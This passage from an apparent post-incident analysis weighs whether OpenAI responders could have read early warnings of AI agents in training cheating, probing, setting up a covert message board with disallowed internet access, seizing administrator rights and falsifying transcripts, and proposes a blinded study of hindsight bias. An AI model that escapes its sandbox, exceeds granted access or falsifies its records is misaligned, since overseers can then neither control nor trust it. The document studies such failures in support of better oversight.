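| May and June: cheating and probing increase in training | Recorded, not understood | Moderate | OpenAI monitored many training runs and has not said whether these were among them |
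| Late May: a team sees the message board and internet access | Understood, not acted on | Low | "Disallowed" may be a later description, and the team may have reported what it saw |
| 26 June: agents gain administrator rights | Recorded, not understood | High | Responders the next day may have seen more than OpenAI reports |
| 27 June: responders trace the port sweep | Understood, not acted on | Moderate | The only public description of what they understood dates from two months later |
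| 5 July: responders find the administrator-level compromise | Recorded, not understood | Moderate | They did understand the break-in and repaired the server, but not why a restart was dangerous |

Every signal in the table was recorded, partly because investigators can only list signals that left a record. The transcripts that agents falsified in July come closest to going unrecorded.

Wohlstetter's argument applies most strongly to the file of 20 April, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for not recognising that file as a warning. It is much weaker for the 27 June alert, which staff had already picked out of the noise. They examined that alert and apparently misjudged it, rather than missing it. The late May sighting could be the more serious failure, since it left OpenAI about six weeks to act, but too little is public to say.

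### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI could publish how many similar alerts had proved harmless before 27 June. If all $n$ earlier alerts were harmless, and the next one is of the same kind, then the rate of harmful alerts is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. 300 harmless alerts would only rule out a rate above 1%, and it would take about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

How much OpenAI could have learned from earlier cases depends on which ones count as similar. It may well have seen thousands of port sweeps from hacking tests, but it had probably seen very few cases of agents using a server as both a message board and a route to other machines. Its experience therefore could not have justified much confidence that this case was safe.

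The written notes from the triage on 27 June would show what OpenAI's responders knew, what they considered, and whether "improvised message board" was their own description or a later one. Interviews would be a poor substitute, because the responders might now remember being more worried than they were. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, how likely various events were. When they were later asked to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

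The best test would be to give the June evidence to experienced responders from other organisations, without telling them the outcome, and ask whether they would stop the run and how likely they thought serious harm was. A second group would get the same evidence and be told the outcome. The difference between the groups' answers would measure the effect of hindsight. If 20% of one group and 50% of the other chose to stop the run, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

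The organisers would have to change the names and some details, because most people in the field have heard of the attack. They would also need to include files from alerts that proved harmless, because otherwise a responder could pass by stopping every run. Somebody who does not know the outcome should assemble the evidence. Fischhoff's students changed their view of which facts mattered once they knew the outcome, and an organiser who knows what happened in July might leave out the distractions that the real responders faced.

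If most of the uninformed group stopped the run and let the harmless runs continue, the signal was readable in June. If most let it continue, OpenAI's staff probably did what their peers would have done, and blaming them would be unfair. It would also be self-defeating unless somebody improved the system, as Fischhoff argues about people who err in fallible systems. The next person on call would have the same evidence and the same reasons to let the run continue.
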